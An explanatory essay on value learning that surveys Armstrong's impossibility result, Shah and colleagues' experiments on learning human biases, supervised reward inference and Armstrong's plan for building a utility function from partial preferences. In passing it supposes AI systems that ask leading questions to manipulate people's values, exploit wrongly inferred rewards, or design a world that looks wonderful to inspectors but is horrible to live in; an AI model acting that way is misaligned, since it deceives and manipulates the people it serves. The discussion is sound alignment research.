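Armstrong had made this case in an earlier post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. One reader objected that the procedures people use to work out each other's wishes are just as hard to identify as the wishes themselves. Armstrong agreed, but thought that neither task was impossible. The reader also refused to accept any AI that acts on what he currently believes another person wants, since he might have bad information or a confused philosophy. Armstrong replied that people's shared models of each other are part of the definition of human values, and that there is nothing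 else in the world for an AI to learn.

Shared judgements can be badly wrong. Until the 1970s, many psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, treating some people's desires as a malfunction. If agreement defines what counts as a bias, that view was correct as long as most experts shared it. If agreement is only evidence, it can be mistaken, but then some further standard must determine when it is.

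The philosopher David Lewis had posed a closely related problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis thought the interpreter also needs general principles about what people are like. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led, which are roughly those the interpreter would have in Karl's place. Under another principle, the interpreter should choose beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does.

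These principles rule out the man who hates everything he does and the agent who loves high numbers. They also suggest an objection to step 3. Lewis regarded them as part of the ordinary theory of what a person is, so anyone who says that Karl wants something has already accepted them, and it may seem odd to call them an added value judgement. If someone had proved that the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations, Lewis would have concluded that there were more principles to find.

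But the principle of charity still requires an assumption about what Karl ought to want, which the physical facts do not contain. When interpreters would all want the same thing in his place, as with the taste of chocolate, the assumption hardly seems worth mentioning. With the woman and her cake, an interpreter who values health and one who values pleasure will both be charitable but disagree about which of her choices was the lapse. Lewis could say that a further principle will decide between them, but nobody has found one, and it would play the role that Armstrong gives to a normative assumption.

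Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. For example, you can predict a chess computer's next move by ignoring its circuits and asking what a player who wants to win would do. Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably. Armstrong has compared his own split into planner and reward function to the intentional stance, but he says that Dennett adopts the stance to predict an agent, while he himself adopts it to find out which preferences to satisfy. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves every prediction unchanged, so Dennett's test cannot show which reward function an AI should serve.

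### Russell's case for studying human cognition

Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of IRL with Ng in 2000, gives psychology a larger role in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He recognises that behaviour can mislead. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, he played moves that guaranteed his defeat. Russell says the reasonable inference is that Lee wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. Russell therefore asks researchers in AI, psychology and neuroscience to learn enough about human cognition to work backwards from behaviour to the underlying preferences, to the extent that people have them.

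He is fairly optimistic because people manage something like this with each other. They can use their own minds to simulate someone else's without knowing how either mind works, an advantage machines lack. Armstrong makes a similar point about shared machinery.

The Go example works because nobody doubts that Lee wanted to win. He was a professional playing for a large prize, in a game whose rules define winning. Given that goal, research on how far ahead people can calculate explains his losing moves very well. If his goal were unknown, the same limit on calculation could equally explain why a player trying to lose didn't lose sooner. Russell's programme is therefore a sound way to fill in the details of the planner once researchers know something about the goals, but the book does not show that cognitive science could provide that knowledge by itself.

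### How much a model has to assume

The claim that every bias model contains value judgements has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a bias model must already contain everything the person values, so nobody could build one without first learning those values, which is the task the model was meant to help with. On the weak reading, it must contain at least one normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and which observation alone cannot establish.

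Armstrong's chocolate auction is a good test. Six accounts fitted the woman's bids, two in which she prefers milk chocolate and four in which she prefers dark. If we assume that nobody enjoys naming a price merely because it is close to a number they have heard, only three accounts remain. If we also assume that the words "sweet" and "sour" only tell her which chocolate is for sale, one account remains. In that account she prefers milk chocolate, values it at €40 and the dark at €30, and moves her bids by €10 towards the number she hears.

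Neither assumption is about milk or dark chocolate. Her favourite and both prices came from her bids, and another woman's bids could have given a different answer under the same assumptions. The strong reading is therefore false, at least for a case like this. Evans and colleagues' model of temptation is similar in that it makes an assumption about delay and uses the data to estimate how much each person valued the café. Such an assumption can also apply to many people, which is why Armstrong prefers learning how humans interpret each other to learning one person's values.

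Armstrong and Mindermann claim only the weak reading. They hope that "with some minimal assumptions about planner and reward", enough data could supply the rest. The arguments from Alice's code, resource rationality and theory of mind support the same conclusion, because in each case the method gave sensible answers after someone had added an assumption much smaller than a full list of the person's values.

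The number of assumptions needed for a whole life is much harder to estimate. The two used for the auction depend on others that people rarely state. Armstrong mentions the assumptions that people want money, treat one euro as being as good as another and are reasonably efficient at getting it. These are uncontroversial, and an AI could probably learn them from almost anyone. But people disagree about the assumptions needed for the rude seller, the prejudice that someone half endorses, the ambition that a parent instilled and the risk that a hiker accepts. In such cases, a researcher who builds a bias model has to take a side.

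## Learning the biases from data instead of assuming them

Evans and colleagues had to name each bias before their method could correct for it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can conclude nothing about values without assumptions about biases. Between these extremes, a researcher could make one or two general assumptions about people's mistakes and learn from the data what the mistakes are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether this works in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Rohin Shah, who also wrote the posts on ambitious value learning, told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that it seemed hard to specify every human bias by hand, so the idea was to "just throw deep learning at the problem".

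Assuming the wrong bias can cause harm. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to finish in two weeks and still misses it. The student misjudged how long the work would take. But a learner that explains every error by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could spend more nights rewriting it.

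### How a program can learn someone's planner

Shah and colleagues simulated people walking around small maps. Each map is a grid of 14 by 14 squares with some walls, and seven of the squares have positive or negative rewards. On each turn the walker moves one square or stays put, and a move sometimes slips sideways. The best policy for a map comes from value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly updates the value V of every square:

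V(s) ← max over a of ( r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)] )

Here r(s) is the reward for being on square s, a is a move, s′ is the square where the walker ends up, E is the average over possible slips, and γ is the discount factor. After enough rounds, the walker's best move is always the one with the highest expected value.

The learned planner is a neural network whose layers imitate ten rounds of this procedure. It has adjustable numbers where the exact procedure has the true odds of slipping, so it can represent a walker who wrongly believes she hardly ever slips. Given the rewards, a training program can adjust the network until its predicted moves match the walker's. It can also keep a trained network fixed and adjust the rewards until the moves match.

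Both directions assume that the walker plans in the same way on similar maps. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every map is technically a single planner too. In practice, one fairly simple network has to account for thousands of maps, which makes it hard to memorise each walker's moves. But this doesn't rule out the sign flip, because if you replace "max" with "min" in the formula and reverse every reward, the walker makes the same moves on every map.

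### Two ways to exclude the opposite values

Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions, each of which removes the flipped solution. In the known-reward method, the program trains on 7,000 maps that include both the walker's policy and her rewards. It learns her planner from these, freezes it, and uses it to infer her rewards on 1,000 other maps. A reader of Kokotajlo's exchange with Armstrong had pointed out that an observer who sees one policy never sees the same planner applied to other reward functions. The known-reward method supplies this missing evidence. A planner that seeks the worst square would predict that she walks into the penalties, but on the 7,000 maps she walks to the prizes.

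The program can distinguish the walker's wishes from their opposites only because of the labels on those maps. If the researcher had reversed every label, the program would have learned a planner that seeks the worst outcome, and would then have inferred the opposite of what the walker wanted on the other 1,000 maps. The normative assumption is therefore that the researcher knows what the walker wanted on the labelled maps.

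For example, suppose the woman who refuses cake at noon and eats it at night also plays cards for money. The researcher assumes that she wants to win, and sees that she plays well when rested and badly when tired. If she plans the same way about cake, the health account is right, because the pleasure account implies that she chooses badly when rested. But Shah and colleagues consider a single planner a very strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. She may be inhibited about eating in front of colleagues but not about playing cards.

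The near-optimal method uses no labels. The program first simulates 7,000 perfectly rational walkers and trains the network to imitate them. It then makes a first guess at the real subjects' rewards from their behaviour, and adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit that behaviour. Because the network starts out imitating walkers who seek the best square, small adjustments are unlikely to make it imitate walkers who seek the worst. The normative assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann described an anonymous paper with a similar design as "a promising first try".

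Filan pointed out that the starting point's influence, and so how rational the method assumes people are, depends on how long the network trains and how large its training steps are. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the rational planner. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first thing he tried.

Assuming near-optimality also does little to settle the case of the cake, because the woman is equally irrational under the health and pleasure accounts and perfectly rational under the greedy account. The experiments rule out the simplest form of the greedy account because they allow rewards for squares but not for moves.

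Shah and Filan ran into the same difficulty when Shah imagined a system that watches someone eat cake through a hidden camera. He said the system should not conclude that she doesn't care about her health, because people are biased towards the short term. Filan replied that someone can care about her lifespan and still eat some cake, and that she also puts on her seatbelt. Shah answered that a learner which assumed perfect rationality would conclude that people want to avoid violent accidents but "don't mind dying of whatever it is that cake causes". A learner can make any behaviour look rational by adding enough distinctions of this kind.

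### Results on simulated walkers

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on twelve kinds of walker. Six always take the move that looks best to them, and of these, one is perfectly rational and five are biased. Two of the biased walkers discount hyperbolically, one Naive and one Sophisticated, like Alice and Beth on their way to the café. An overconfident walker underestimates the chance of slipping and cuts close to the penalties, an underconfident one makes needless detours, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. The other six are versions of these that choose by the Boltzmann formula.

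For each method, the researchers calculated the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The table shows each method's average score for the walkers without random noise, the walkers with it, and all twelve.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a rational walker | 87% | 47% | 67% |
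| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann walker | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Known-reward method | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Near-optimal method | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for the walkers without noise, the learning methods did no better than a network that assumed rationality, although five of these six walkers were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker who eventually reaches the best square still shows where that square is, which is most of what the learner needs.

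The clearest gain came from the known-reward method on the noisy walkers who discount hyperbolically. It earned about 99% of the possible reward for both the Naive and the Sophisticated type, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption. The near-optimal method earned 76% and 77%, so it hardly corrected for temptation. Its main advantage was that researchers didn't need to know in advance whether the walker was noisy.

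The paper concludes that the benefit of learning the biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a learned planner. For a perfectly rational walker, the exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Shah thought the network probably ran through too few rounds to plan optimally.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the exact planner did very badly when its assumption was wrong, earning only 9% for the walker whose sole imperfection was Boltzmann noise. But an exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten all the methods in the table. Shah told Filan that a researcher happy to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. The 80% in the table therefore understates how well the standard assumption can do.

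Removing the near-optimal starting point had the most striking effect. When the network and the rewards were trained together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, about as much as random rewards would. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* had predicted that a method without assumptions would infer the opposite of what people want, but these rewards were closer to arbitrary.

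Yet this version predicted the walkers' moves better than the others did. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of a rational walker's moves, compared with 64% for the near-optimal method and 26% for the exact planner. These figures are low partly because several moves are often equally good. The learned rewards helped the network to predict moves, but a high number on a square no longer meant that the walker wanted to go there. This is the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it arose here without anyone designing the program to produce it. A researcher who could check only the predictions would have chosen this method, even though its rewards were worthless.

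### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

If the learned planner is the weak part, a researcher who knows the rewards behind some examples of behaviour could leave it out. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one. The model learns to infer the reward from the behaviour without modelling how the person plans. They treat behaviour as an indication of someone's goal, not necessarily an attempt to reach it, so pointing at a cup counts as evidence just as picking it up does. One part of the model condenses recordings of the behaviour into a summary, and another uses that summary to estimate the reward in a given situation.

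They prove that with enough examples the estimate R̂ approaches the average reward among everyone who behaves in that way:

R̂(s) → E[ R(s) | behaviour ]

An AI that maximises this estimate gets the highest expected reward possible from the same evidence. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the right answer, and that the examples cover every situation and come from the same distribution as the cases the AI will meet later.

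In the cake example, suppose that 90% of the women in the training examples who refuse at noon and eat at night value health, and 10% value pleasure. The model learns to score refusing at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so an AI that uses the model refuses the cake on both occasions. The 90% figure comes from the labels and could not be learned from behaviour alone. The theorem assumes that the labels are correct, and a model trained on reversed labels would learn the opposite values just as easily.

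The experiments used a simulated robot arm. A score of 1 means the hand or the object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means that on average it was no closer than at the start. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a particular place, but the learner saw only brief gestures towards the place. An arm trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an arm trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored about 0 because the gestures didn't show how to pick up the object.

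In a harder test, the demonstrator drew a circle around a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the real goal, which the arm then had to reach. With the largest training set, the arm scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 it achieved with the true rewards, while the imitation methods left it further from the goal than it started. This demonstrator resembles the flipped planner because she systematically heads for the wrong place. The model could interpret her correctly because the training examples showed what people who draw such circles want.

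The method needs many labels. When the arm only had to reach a point, 8,000 labelled observations gave a score of 0.50 and 80,000 gave 0.79. When it had to move an object, 8,000 gave 0.02 and 320,000 gave 0.77. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that if the examples left out regions the arm might later explore, the model could mistakenly assign high rewards there, and the arm would exploit them. An AI with more freedom than the people it learned from would often be in regions the examples left out.

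The version published in 2026 also includes the simulated walkers. Schwarzer and colleagues report near-ceiling performance on that benchmark, which suggests that the points Shah and colleagues lost to an imperfect planner were an engineering problem. In both studies, however, programs rather than real people generated all the walks and gestures, and the researchers knew the true rewards because they had written them.

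### Where known rewards could come from

With real people, a researcher can sometimes assign the goal. The players of Wikispeedia had to reach a target page, and Lee Sedol had to win at Go. Such cases show how people plan, provided they accept the goal and care about nothing else. Shah called the known-reward method "unrealistic in practice", but Filan thought it somewhat less so, because economists can pay participants in lottery tickets. A second €100 may be worth less to someone than the first, but a second ticket adds as much to the chance of winning as the first. If she maximises expected utility and wants the prize, two tickets are worth twice as much to her as one.

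The calculation works only for someone who handles probabilities rationally. Many people don't, as the Allais paradox shows, so the lottery removes one unknown only on the assumption that a particular bias is absent. The calculation also stops working once the participant holds all the tickets.

Other assumptions are easier to accept. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming only that they don't want to hit obstacles. Few drivers would object to that assumption, and we can learn a good deal about their mistakes from it. But we can't use it to tell whether someone who takes the river road has misjudged the time or likes the view.

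Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot expect to know the true reward function when people's goals are implicit or involve trade-offs, as they do in most of life. They suggest two ways to estimate it, neither of which they tested. Researchers could observe people in everyday settings and ask them to label their goals, rewards or preferences, or they could infer rewards from speech and facial expressions.

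They did test two other kinds of label, the location of the goal and the best action in each situation, and both worked about as well as rewards. But labels for the best action limit the model to what the labeller could do, as imitation does, so reward labels suit the ambitious plan better.

A robot can also ask for the information it lacks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table and moves the cup past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In their model, each feature of the task has its own β, which measures how much attention she pays to it. As with the driver's choice of road, her behaviour reveals only the product of β and how much she cares about the feature. The robot looks for features that vary widely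 between demonstrations, says which ones it is unsure about, and asks her to demonstrate again with those in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than questions chosen at random.

The questions work because the method assumes that what a person does after a reminder reflects what they want. It also assumes that a language model can identify in advance which features people are likely to care about. Both assumptions seem safe for choices about coffee and laptops. But reminding the woman with the cake that her colleagues are watching would also change her behaviour, and on the pleasure account her inhibition would cause that change.

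When people label their own goals for the training data, researchers still have to decide how much weight to give their answers. Someone asked what she wanted from a career may name the salary her parents taught her to want, or defend a choice she regrets. A mistake shared by many labellers would not average out, because the model would learn to reproduce it.

A researcher could collect reliable labels for card games and driving, and hope that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they choose a career. The theorem of Schwarzer and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the later cases to resemble the examples. Shah and colleagues' assumption of a single planner is also least plausible when the tasks are so different. To test whether the mistakes are the same, the researcher would need to know what at least some people really wanted from their careers.

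## Armstrong's plan to construct preferences from chosen assumptions

To check whether people make the same mistakes in their careers as at cards, a researcher would need a standard for what they really wanted from their careers, and Armstrong proposed choosing one. In 2019, while at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he published Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for building one person's utility function from comparisons she makes in her own mind. Because he accepted his own impossibility result, he picked some assumptions, wrote them down and asked people to criticise them.

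Armstrong wanted an adequate utility function, one that keeps most of what a person cares about and does not end in disaster. He did not look for the one correct account of her values, because no theory of a single correct account explains how to find it. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, similarly aimed to extract a consistent reward function from one person's contradictory values. He thought an elegant theory might be dangerous, since its elegance could come from dropping preferences that people really have.

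### Preferences as comparisons in the mind

The plan starts from the assumption that a person's preferences are the comparisons she makes inside her mental models. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone who is going to a film and would like a friend to come. Her mental model contains herself, the film and the friend, and she compares the friend being there with the friend not being there. Almost everything else could be different without affecting her wish. Armstrong calls such a comparison a partial preference, and it has a weight that measures how strongly she feels it.

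His first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, compared only two situations at a time and held everything else fixed. It could not express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better", so he later allowed a partial preference to rank any number of situations.

Theorem 1 of the paper with Mindermann does not apply to this definition, because the theorem concerns only policies, and two people with the same policy may have different mental models.

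For example, if the woman who eats cake at night pictures herself feeling ill the next morning as she reaches for it, her comparison favours the health account. If at noon she pictures her colleagues' faces and wishes they would leave, her comparison favours the pleasure account.

Besides gathering the additional evidence, someone must decide that comparisons in the mind are what count, rather than habits, bodily needs or the opinions a person would reach after years of reflection. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption. He defends it in the interview by saying that people who know they are lying usually notice a gap between what they are saying and what they are thinking of as the better option. On this view, what people say and do is evidence of their preferences but does not define them.

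The assumption implies that two beings who always behave identically could want different things. Some versions of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, rule this out.

Armstrong summarised the plan in *Ultra-simplified research agenda* (November 2019). In his view, an AI needs the theory of mind that people use on one another. Because people cannot easily spell out this theory, he expected that designers would have to build it in deliberately.

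### What a thought stands for

Suppose an AI finds a state in someone's brain that corresponds to the thought "I wish I was rich". It has to work out which part stands for "I", which for "rich" and which for wishing. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats it as an empirical matter, as he did with the code of Alice the poker player. If a mental variable reliably predicts something in the world, such as the money in the person's bank account, the AI may take it to stand for that thing. Without limits on the search for such links, the AI would find false ones, because a complicated enough combination of brain states will match almost anything by chance.

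The sign flip could return at this stage, because a state that marks outcomes as good and one that marks them as bad might look alike until the AI learned what else goes with each. Armstrong relies on what he calls a web of connotations, the many other ideas that usually accompany a concept. For instance, people who want "natural" products often take the word to imply healthy, traditional and non-polluting. These ideas still make sense in a future where "natural" no longer does, so the AI can use them to extend the preference.

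Some of what Armstrong's method finds will not be worth keeping. People are afraid to touch fire and would not want to lose that fear, but someone afraid of flying might. Amusement parks are a harder case, because visitors don't want to be paralysed with fear but don't want to feel completely safe either.

### Asking without leading

People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that while explaining an idea he is not thinking about his political beliefs or his taste in music, although he could bring them to mind as soon as someone asked. He compares this to translators, who can retrieve much of their knowledge only when they see the words to be translated. To learn all of a person's preferences, an AI would therefore have to ask questions or predict the answers.

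Asking people about their preferences can create new ones. Armstrong argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that if chance events determine people's future values, a powerful AI could arrange those events. An AI rewarded for satisfying the values it learned by questioning someone would have a reason to ask leading questions.

He therefore counts only her answers to one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that leave her in roughly the same state of mind as before. He accepts "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a long and moving description of life in space. In principle, the AI would work out her answer to each question as if it were the first she had been asked.

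Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, considers someone's attitude to a violin and concludes that an AI could ask one hypothetical question, or perhaps two, before that attitude changed and spoiled the later answers. Much later, a reader asked whether the first answer might be the spoiled one, since the others come after more thought. Armstrong's limit protects people from manipulation, but it also favours their first reactions, which is a second normative assumption that people who value careful reflection may not share.

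In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong discusses whether to risk lives to save a holy relic from a fire. One person may think at once that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a life. Another may think that millions have worshipped the relic, so saving it is worth even ten lives. Each of these is a simple partial preference, since it involves one mental model and one comparison. But even a short question can prompt a long chain of thought, and an answer that combines several such thoughts is a composite preference, which the AI should separate into its parts.

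A reader of Armstrong's posts doubted that the mental models exist before anyone asks. A person who is offered tea or coffee may have no preference until she imagines a large coffee and a small tea, and a different wording would have made her imagine something else. Armstrong's method would treat this variation as noise and average over many wordings. If every wording produced a different answer, it would give her preference a low weight.

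The method also depends on when the AI asks. Armstrong defines the utility function for a person at a particular moment, so the woman with the cake might have one function at noon and another at night. He suggests averaging over a period. An average over a short period will reflect passing urges, but a longer period will give others more time to manipulate her.

### Combining the comparisons

The AI next has to turn thousands of narrow comparisons into a function that scores every possible situation. It first groups similar comparisons and extends each group to new circumstances. A fear of being mugged in an alley, for instance, might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Armstrong left this work to machine learning. He also gave less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations, because he thought people's ideas become unreliable there.

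At its simplest, the combination is a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁ · u₁(x) + w₂ · u₂(x) + …

Here x is a situation, each u scores it by one group of preferences, and each w is that group's weight. Armstrong expected a sum to produce compromises by itself, because few preferences are exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play violent online games.

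He later found that adding up the comparisons directly gives absurd results, which he describes in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to dinner, a concert to a film, dinner to a film, dinner to bowling and dinner to cards, all with a weight of 1. The winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser drops half a point. The concert wins twice and scores 1. Dinner wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1, although she prefers the concert to dinner. If she also prefers dinner to a walk, dinner scores 1.5 and ranks above the concert.

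Armstrong replaced the sum with a rule that treats each weight as a target for the gap in utility between two options. If U(a) and U(b) are the utilities of the preferred option and the other one, the AI chooses U to minimise:

Σ w · (w − (U(a) − U(b)))²

If dinner is set at 0, the concert now scores 2/3, the film −2/3, and bowling and cards −1 each. The rule puts the concert 4/3 above the film, a compromise between the gap of 1 implied by her direct comparison of the two and the gap of 2 implied by the two steps through dinner. Adding the walk doesn't change the order of the concert and dinner.

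If no comparison links two groups of situations, the rule cannot place them on one scale, so Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. A reader had already shown why this is worrying when Armstrong used a similar convention in an earlier version. Suppose someone thinks that more social connection is better once everybody has food, water and shelter, and that if she lived in extreme poverty, she would want a good social safety net. If both preferences have a weight of 1 and nothing links them, extreme poverty with a safety net scores +0.5, while a world where everyone is fed and housed but lonely scores −0.5. One more question would correct this, but the AI has to recognise that it needs to ask.

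### Preferences about oneself and about one's preferences

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, differently from preferences about the world, such as wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, and adding up their scores might sacrifice one of them entirely. Suppose one life scores 9 for understanding physics and 1 for being a loyal friend, while another scores 5 and 4. The sum favours the first life by 10 to 9, but the lower of the two scores favours the second by 4 to 1. Armstrong uses a smoothed minimum, which gives most of the influence to whichever preference is least satisfied. A minimum makes sense only if the scales have comparable starting points, which he would take from the person's idea of how things are now.

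People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's procedure, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it refers to. The woman with the cake might have a craving with a weight of 0.6 and a concern for her health with a weight of 0.5. If eating the cake scores +1 for the craving and −1 for her health, the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, and she should eat it. But if she also wants cravings to influence her less, and this meta-preference halves the craving's weight, the sum is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and she should decline.

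Halving is only one possible rule. In his own worked example, Armstrong subtracts the weight of the meta-preference from the weight of the preference. Another designer might reduce the preference by a percentage. If the meta-preference has a weight of 0.15, these rules disagree:

| How the meta-preference acts | Weight of the craving | Sum for eating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 0.60 | +0.10 | Eat |
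| It halves the craving | 0.30 | −0.20 | Decline |
| It subtracts 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.05 | Decline |
| It reduces the craving by 15% | 0.51 | +0.01 | Eat |

She may have other meta-preferences. If she also wishes she worried less about food, and this subtracts 0.15 from her concern for health, the sum under the subtraction rule returns to 0.45 − 0.35 = +0.1. The two meta-preferences correspond to the health and pleasure accounts. Armstrong's procedure replaces the question of which choice was the lapse with a question about weights, which the AI can at least investigate by asking her. The designer still chooses the rule for applying the weights.

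Armstrong also lets the person's own views change the rule. Some philosophers, for example, would want their considered principles to count for more than their everyday wishes. But the procedure needs a default rule first, because otherwise it might never produce an answer. Loops are also a danger, because "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference and could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong avoids most loops by ranking meta-preferences in levels and letting each affect only those below it, but he had no solution for wishes that refer to themselves.

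When someone's preferences contradict each other, Armstrong suggests in *Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences* explaining the contradiction and asking her to decide, using several versions of the question. He expected people like him to agree on whether the number of lives saved should outweigh most other things in medicine, but he expected wildly different answers about population ethics, the study of how to value future populations of different sizes. If small changes in the question change the answer, he gives the preference little weight. Her reasoned verdict overrides her other preferences only if she gives reason a great deal of weight.

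The procedure corrects mistakes about facts but not bad values. If a man wants to date someone because he believes it would make him happy and respected, the AI records that he wants happiness and respect. If he is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the AI would steer him away from it. A bigot's utility function, however, will be bigoted. Armstrong left for later how to combine different people's utility functions, although he suggested removing the wish to harm others before combining them.

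### Checks against disaster

The procedure uses all of a person's preferences, which gives some protection against bad results. If a mixture of her wishes about pain and personal growth favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would counteract it. Armstrong also wanted designers to test the procedure in artificial environments and to compare the finished function with a few criteria of their own. As a last precaution, someone could have the power to reject the function.

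It is unclear how the checks could identify a disaster, since a utility function built from everything a person values seems to leave no other standard to judge it by. Armstrong answered that some concerns can't be expressed as partial preferences. For example, an AI might design a world that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but would be horrible to live in. People can recognise this danger without being able to turn it into a weighted comparison. He also hoped that a rough approximation of the procedure would be enough to avoid most disasters.

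### The sorting robot

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied nearly the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has a few partial preferences. It prefers a cube in the cube bin to one on the floor, and a cube on the floor to one in the egg bin or on the belt. The same holds for eggs with the bins reversed, except that the robot cares less about eggs. It also dislikes seeing any object move along the belt towards the exit. Armstrong asked it each question in many wordings, so every preference has an average weight and a spread.

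The first surprise was that the robot's values for eggs on the belt made no sense. The robot cares so little about eggs that its preference for the floor over the belt had a weight of zero. No comparison linked eggs on the belt with eggs elsewhere, so the procedure gave both groups the same average. If the belt had four positions, each one point worse than the last, they would score +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. An egg at the first position would score higher than an egg on the floor, which scores 0, even though the belt is carrying it out of the room. The same effect appears in the example of poverty and loneliness.

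The robot's weak meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter then removed the belt from the utility function altogether. Its weight was small compared with some of the rewards for the belt, but it acted on the preferences behind those rewards, which were weaker still. Here the result was an improvement, because it got rid of the strange values. But in the same way, a person's slight wish for tidy principles could delete something that makes a large difference to the outcome.

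The robot also wanted its preferences about eggs and cubes to be symmetrical. That meta-preference was too weak to make them fully symmetrical, so they ended up nearly equal. A third meta-preference, about the procedure itself, reduced the weight of any preference that varied a lot between wordings. Armstrong mixed the results with and without this reduction, in proportions that depended on a default weight for the standard procedure. The robot has no preference about that weight, so the designer has to choose it.

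Armstrong then added a second robot. Before work begins, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them sorts an object. Halfway through, it cares a great deal about its own contribution if it has fallen behind. An AI could use either the robot's present opinion or the one it will have later. If the robot strongly wishes to follow its later opinion, the AI uses that one, even if the robot is currently mistaken about what that opinion will be. Otherwise the AI follows a default.

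Purple objects then appear on the belt. The robot could ignore them, give a partial reward for sorting them by shape, or use the two spare bins for things that are neither eggs nor cubes. Armstrong found nothing in the robot's original preferences that made one of these options correct. Later objects change shape, float or glow, and a button can stop them from arriving. Whether the robot values pressing the button depends on which of the earlier utility functions it ended up with.

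The example showed Armstrong where his procedure needed work, and he thought there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He invented the robot and its preferences, and he assumed that machine learning would recognise which differences between wordings were unimportant. The example shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but not that an AI could carry it out on a person.

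### Where familiar concepts run out

The purple objects are a small example of what Armstrong considered the greatest difficulty, which is that human values are underdefined. He also described them as contradictory, changeable and manipulable, but told the Future of Life Institute that those problems were relatively easy to handle. Suppose a country elects a leader who starts to act like a dictator. Citizens may believe in resisting tyranny and also in putting up with bad governments until the next election. The case resembles both tyranny and bad government, so they may have no preference about it until they decide which it is. For this reason Armstrong wanted people to avoid futures in which their moral categories stop working, though he did not object to a hugely transformed world.

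One reader questioned how widely Armstrong's categories apply. The reader cared about the existence of good conscious experiences, but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Nobody knows how to extend that concern to every possible arrangement of matter, and the reader did not see how standard machine learning could do it. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, so the reader thought an AI would first have to learn how philosophy works.

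Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet good enough and said the question belonged with symbol grounding, but that doesn't answer it. His method grounds a concept using the ideas that normally accompany it, and it works because most mental models concern ordinary life, where consciousness goes with faces, voices and brains. Computer programs that describe their feelings have some of these features without the others, so they pose the same problem for the concept of consciousness as the purple cube did for the robot. In such cases, a designer's choice could decide whether vast numbers of beings matter.

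### Whether a utility function is the right result

Another reader thought designers plausibly need some formal way to combine preferences, but was not convinced that it should produce a utility function. Some things people want from an AI concern how it makes decisions, for example, that it accept correction. To express such a preference as a utility function, a designer would have to translate a judgement about decisions into a score for states of the world, and each translation adds a chance of error.

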